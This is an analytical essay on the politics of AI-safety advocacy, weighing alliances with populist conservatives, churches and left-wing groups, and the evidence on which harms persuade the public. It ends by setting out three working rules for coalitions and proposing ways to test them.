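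Leicht thought the Republican platform suited some AI policies, including those on American jobs and competition with China. He thought it did not naturally suit extensive oversight of the leading companies or less adversarial treaties with China. Josh Hawley's bill to test models for loss of control suggests that Leicht was too pessimistic about oversight. He has been right about treaties so far, since no Republican senator signed the September letter asking Trump to negotiate one.

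In *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the conference where Geoffrey Miller spoke, the user dr_s doubted that the conservatives' reasons for opposing AI would last, since a conservative chatbot might satisfy many of them. dr_s trusted religious groups more and would "definitely ally with the Catholic Church". The outreach to churches partly supports this view, since Southern Baptists had a position on AI before safety groups approached pastors, and Pope Leo contradicted Trump about the danger. But most of the churches' reasons concern how people use AI, and would not justify a ban on building it.

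### Whether the allies follow Trump

Miller asked how many Trump supporters dr_s had actually talked to about AI safety. The question was fair, since dr_s was relying on the speakers' quoted remarks and the movement's past behaviour. In reply, dr_s raised a bigger worry, that Trump's movement depends on personal loyalty to him, which gives it "a single point of failure". If Trump decided AI was good, dr_s argued, many of the allies would "evaporate".

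Trump's "hoax" posts in September 2026 were close to the test dr_s had in mind, and the best-known allies did not back down. Bannon and more than a dozen Republican lawmakers still said the danger was real. Joe Allen had told Spitfire News in March that he supported Trump for reasons other than his handling of AI, and that the president had recently been wrong more than once. Allen also thinks other politicians can counter Trump's influence. He told Woolf that when Marsha Blackburn or Marjorie Taylor Greene criticises AI companies, people who look up to them become suspicious too.

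But contradicting Trump in an interview carries much less political risk than defeating him on a bill. When the White House objected in writing to a safety bill in Utah, the state's Republican legislators set the bill aside. The allies seem willing to disagree with Trump about AI, but there is little evidence that they would act against his wishes.

Loyalty could also help the advocates. Amy Kremer of Humans First told Transformer, "I know the president can be moved on issues." If she is right, a loyal supporter has a better chance of persuading him than a safety researcher, and many of his followers would probably change their views with him.

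### Whether anyone can steer a movement

Leicht made a broader case against popular campaigns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Members of a movement commit themselves to particular demands and tend to treat any change as a betrayal, but safety experts keep changing their demands as the technology changes. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be demanding something unworkable.

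Members also can't tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths and shift their focus from seat belts to speed limits in response. Leicht therefore expected simpler grievances with larger constituencies to take over.

The campaign against data centers looks much like this. Humans First began with warnings about superintelligence, but by September it was telling people in Utah that it wanted local residents to have a say in planning. The left has the same problem. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety advocates as "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind a 2026 bill to halt data center construction. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, but his co-sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement,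 deepfakes and electricity costs. Leicht's later essay *Seductive Salience* is subtitled "AI politics will be about politics, not AI".

A call to ban superintelligence partly answers Leicht, because it doesn't have to change with every new model. The Future of Life Institute published such a call seven weeks after his essay. The call has stayed the same, but the experts would still have to work out which bill supporters should back.

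Leicht also predicted that opponents would use the organisers' funding to discredit genuine public concern, and the attacks on Humans First support his prediction. He thought the campaign against the moratorium had succeeded because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. But it was less spontaneous than he suggests. Safety groups ran a petition and helped organise state legislators, and their involvement did not discredit the campaign. Organising openly seems much safer than founding a "grassroots" group and lending it money.

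Instead, he favours narrow organisations that each represent a real constituency. He praises Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on laws against sexual images of children. A network of pastors or parents could do something similar without joining one large movement.

Alexander McCoy, who then led the progressive wing of Humans First, considered such caution a kind of "anti-politics". He argued in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that have organised will shape the law. That is a good reason to organise, but narrow groups can lobby Congress too.

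### Starting with everyday concerns

McCoy wanted protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He called these issues the "symptoms" of a disease, which was that unaccountable billionaires were gathering enormous power. He thought extinction warnings described the same disease. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination".

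The best evidence for this approach comes from a randomised trial in Britain, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur. The Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

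American conservatives might rank these harms differently. Petition signing rates also seem to vary widely between studies, since only about 3% signed in Battiston and colleagues' experiment in three other countries. Still, people in Hood County, Texas, who fought data centers over water and noise behaved much as the British results would predict.

Extinction warnings may work better on politicians. According to the same post, ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used them to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back safety measures. The post also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms.

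The strategy depends on the opposite effect, in which people who start with immediate harms go on to support rules for the most advanced models. The post acknowledges that this is unproven, and cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The act followed the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, after she saw harmful content on Instagram, and it created a broad system of regulation that the government later extended to chatbots. But chatbots and Instagram are both products that children use, while a model still in training can be dangerous before the public has seen it.

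Leicht objects that a movement that campaigns on everything will drop the issue of extinction when it has to compromise. The FRONTIER Act shows how easily the issues can be separated, since parents who care only about chatbots have little stake in its rules for advanced models. One reader of the Transformer article worried instead that a package of left-wing causes would never persuade a right-wing administration.

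### The moral objection

Kremer still says that Trump won the 2020 election. Someone who considers that lie a threat to democracy can object to giving her a job or a platform, even if she would help pass a good AI law.

The strength of this objection depends partly on how likely disaster is. Suppose an alliance would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1% of its current level. For someone who puts the risk at 90%, that is a reduction of 0.9 percentage points, while for someone who puts it at 5%, it is only 0.05. The first person could reasonably accept allies whom the second would refuse. Even dr_s was willing to grant that survival might matter more than liberal democracy, and objected mainly that these allies were unreliable.

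A short post, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, defends uncomfortable coalitions by pointing out that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny worked with white supremacists against Putin. Navalny is widely admired, but that doesn't show he was right to work with them, and Putin stayed in power.

The alliance may also harm people outside it. Spitfire News reports that Blackburn strongly implied that her Kids Online Safety Act was meant to limit what children could read about being transgender. A safety advocate who supports such a bill to win her vote on AI would be giving up something that matters to other people.

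Some people gain more standing from an alliance than others. Bannon didn't need the Future of Life Institute to find an audience, whereas the Center for AI Safety founded and lent money to the group Kremer now leads. But refusing all contact with people who contested the 2020 election would exclude Hawley, the first senator to announce that he would object to certifying the result, and would probably make it impossible to lobby a Republican Congress. Meeting an elected official about a bill is easier to defend than paying for an activist's campaign.

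### Three working rules

Advocates can turn these arguments into at least three rules for dealing with possible allies.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main problem | Relevant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups make one shared demand | Nobody has to adopt an ally's other causes | Allies can still use each other's names, as abortion opponents did over cloning | The Senate's vote against the moratorium |
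| Allies share an organisation | They can plan together and reach each other's supporters | Members have to trust each other, and critics can attack the shared money | Humans First, which split the month after its launch |
| Advocates avoid contact | They avoid association costs and most of the moral objection | They give up any influence over populists, who will campaign anyway | None; nearly every campaign involved some contact |

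Working through separate groups looks like the best way to block a bill, mainly because it has fewer drawbacks, but it is not clearly better for passing one. Safety advocates, Bannon and church leaders all signed the May 2026 letter asking Trump for mandatory testing, but he signed an order that ruled it out. A joint organisation might be better at working out the details of a law, but Humans First broke up before it could try.

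Researchers could compare these approaches by showing Republicans and Democrats the same bill on testing advanced AI models, backed by a safety group alone, by a safety group and a populist group separately, or by one joint organisation. Some participants would then learn who funded the campaign, or read an attack on it by Trump. The researchers should measure support for that bill, offer participants a real petition to sign, and ask again two months later. If the joint organisation lost much more support after the attack than the separate groups did, that would be a strong reason not to merge.

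Anyone could also check the public record to see how many of the 60 or so signers of the May letter still asked for mandatory approval after Trump called the danger a hoax and reached his accord with the companies. If most stopped asking, dr_s was largely right about them.

The new Congress will provide another test of these alliances. If Democratic offices stop meeting safety groups that signed letters with Bannon, associating with such allies does enough harm to justify avoiding them. If the offices keep meeting those groups but refuse to see Humans First, the problem is more likely to be joint organisations or Kremer. And if the FRONTIER Act comes to a vote, interviews with its Republican supporters could show whether a populist ally, a church or a safety group influenced them.
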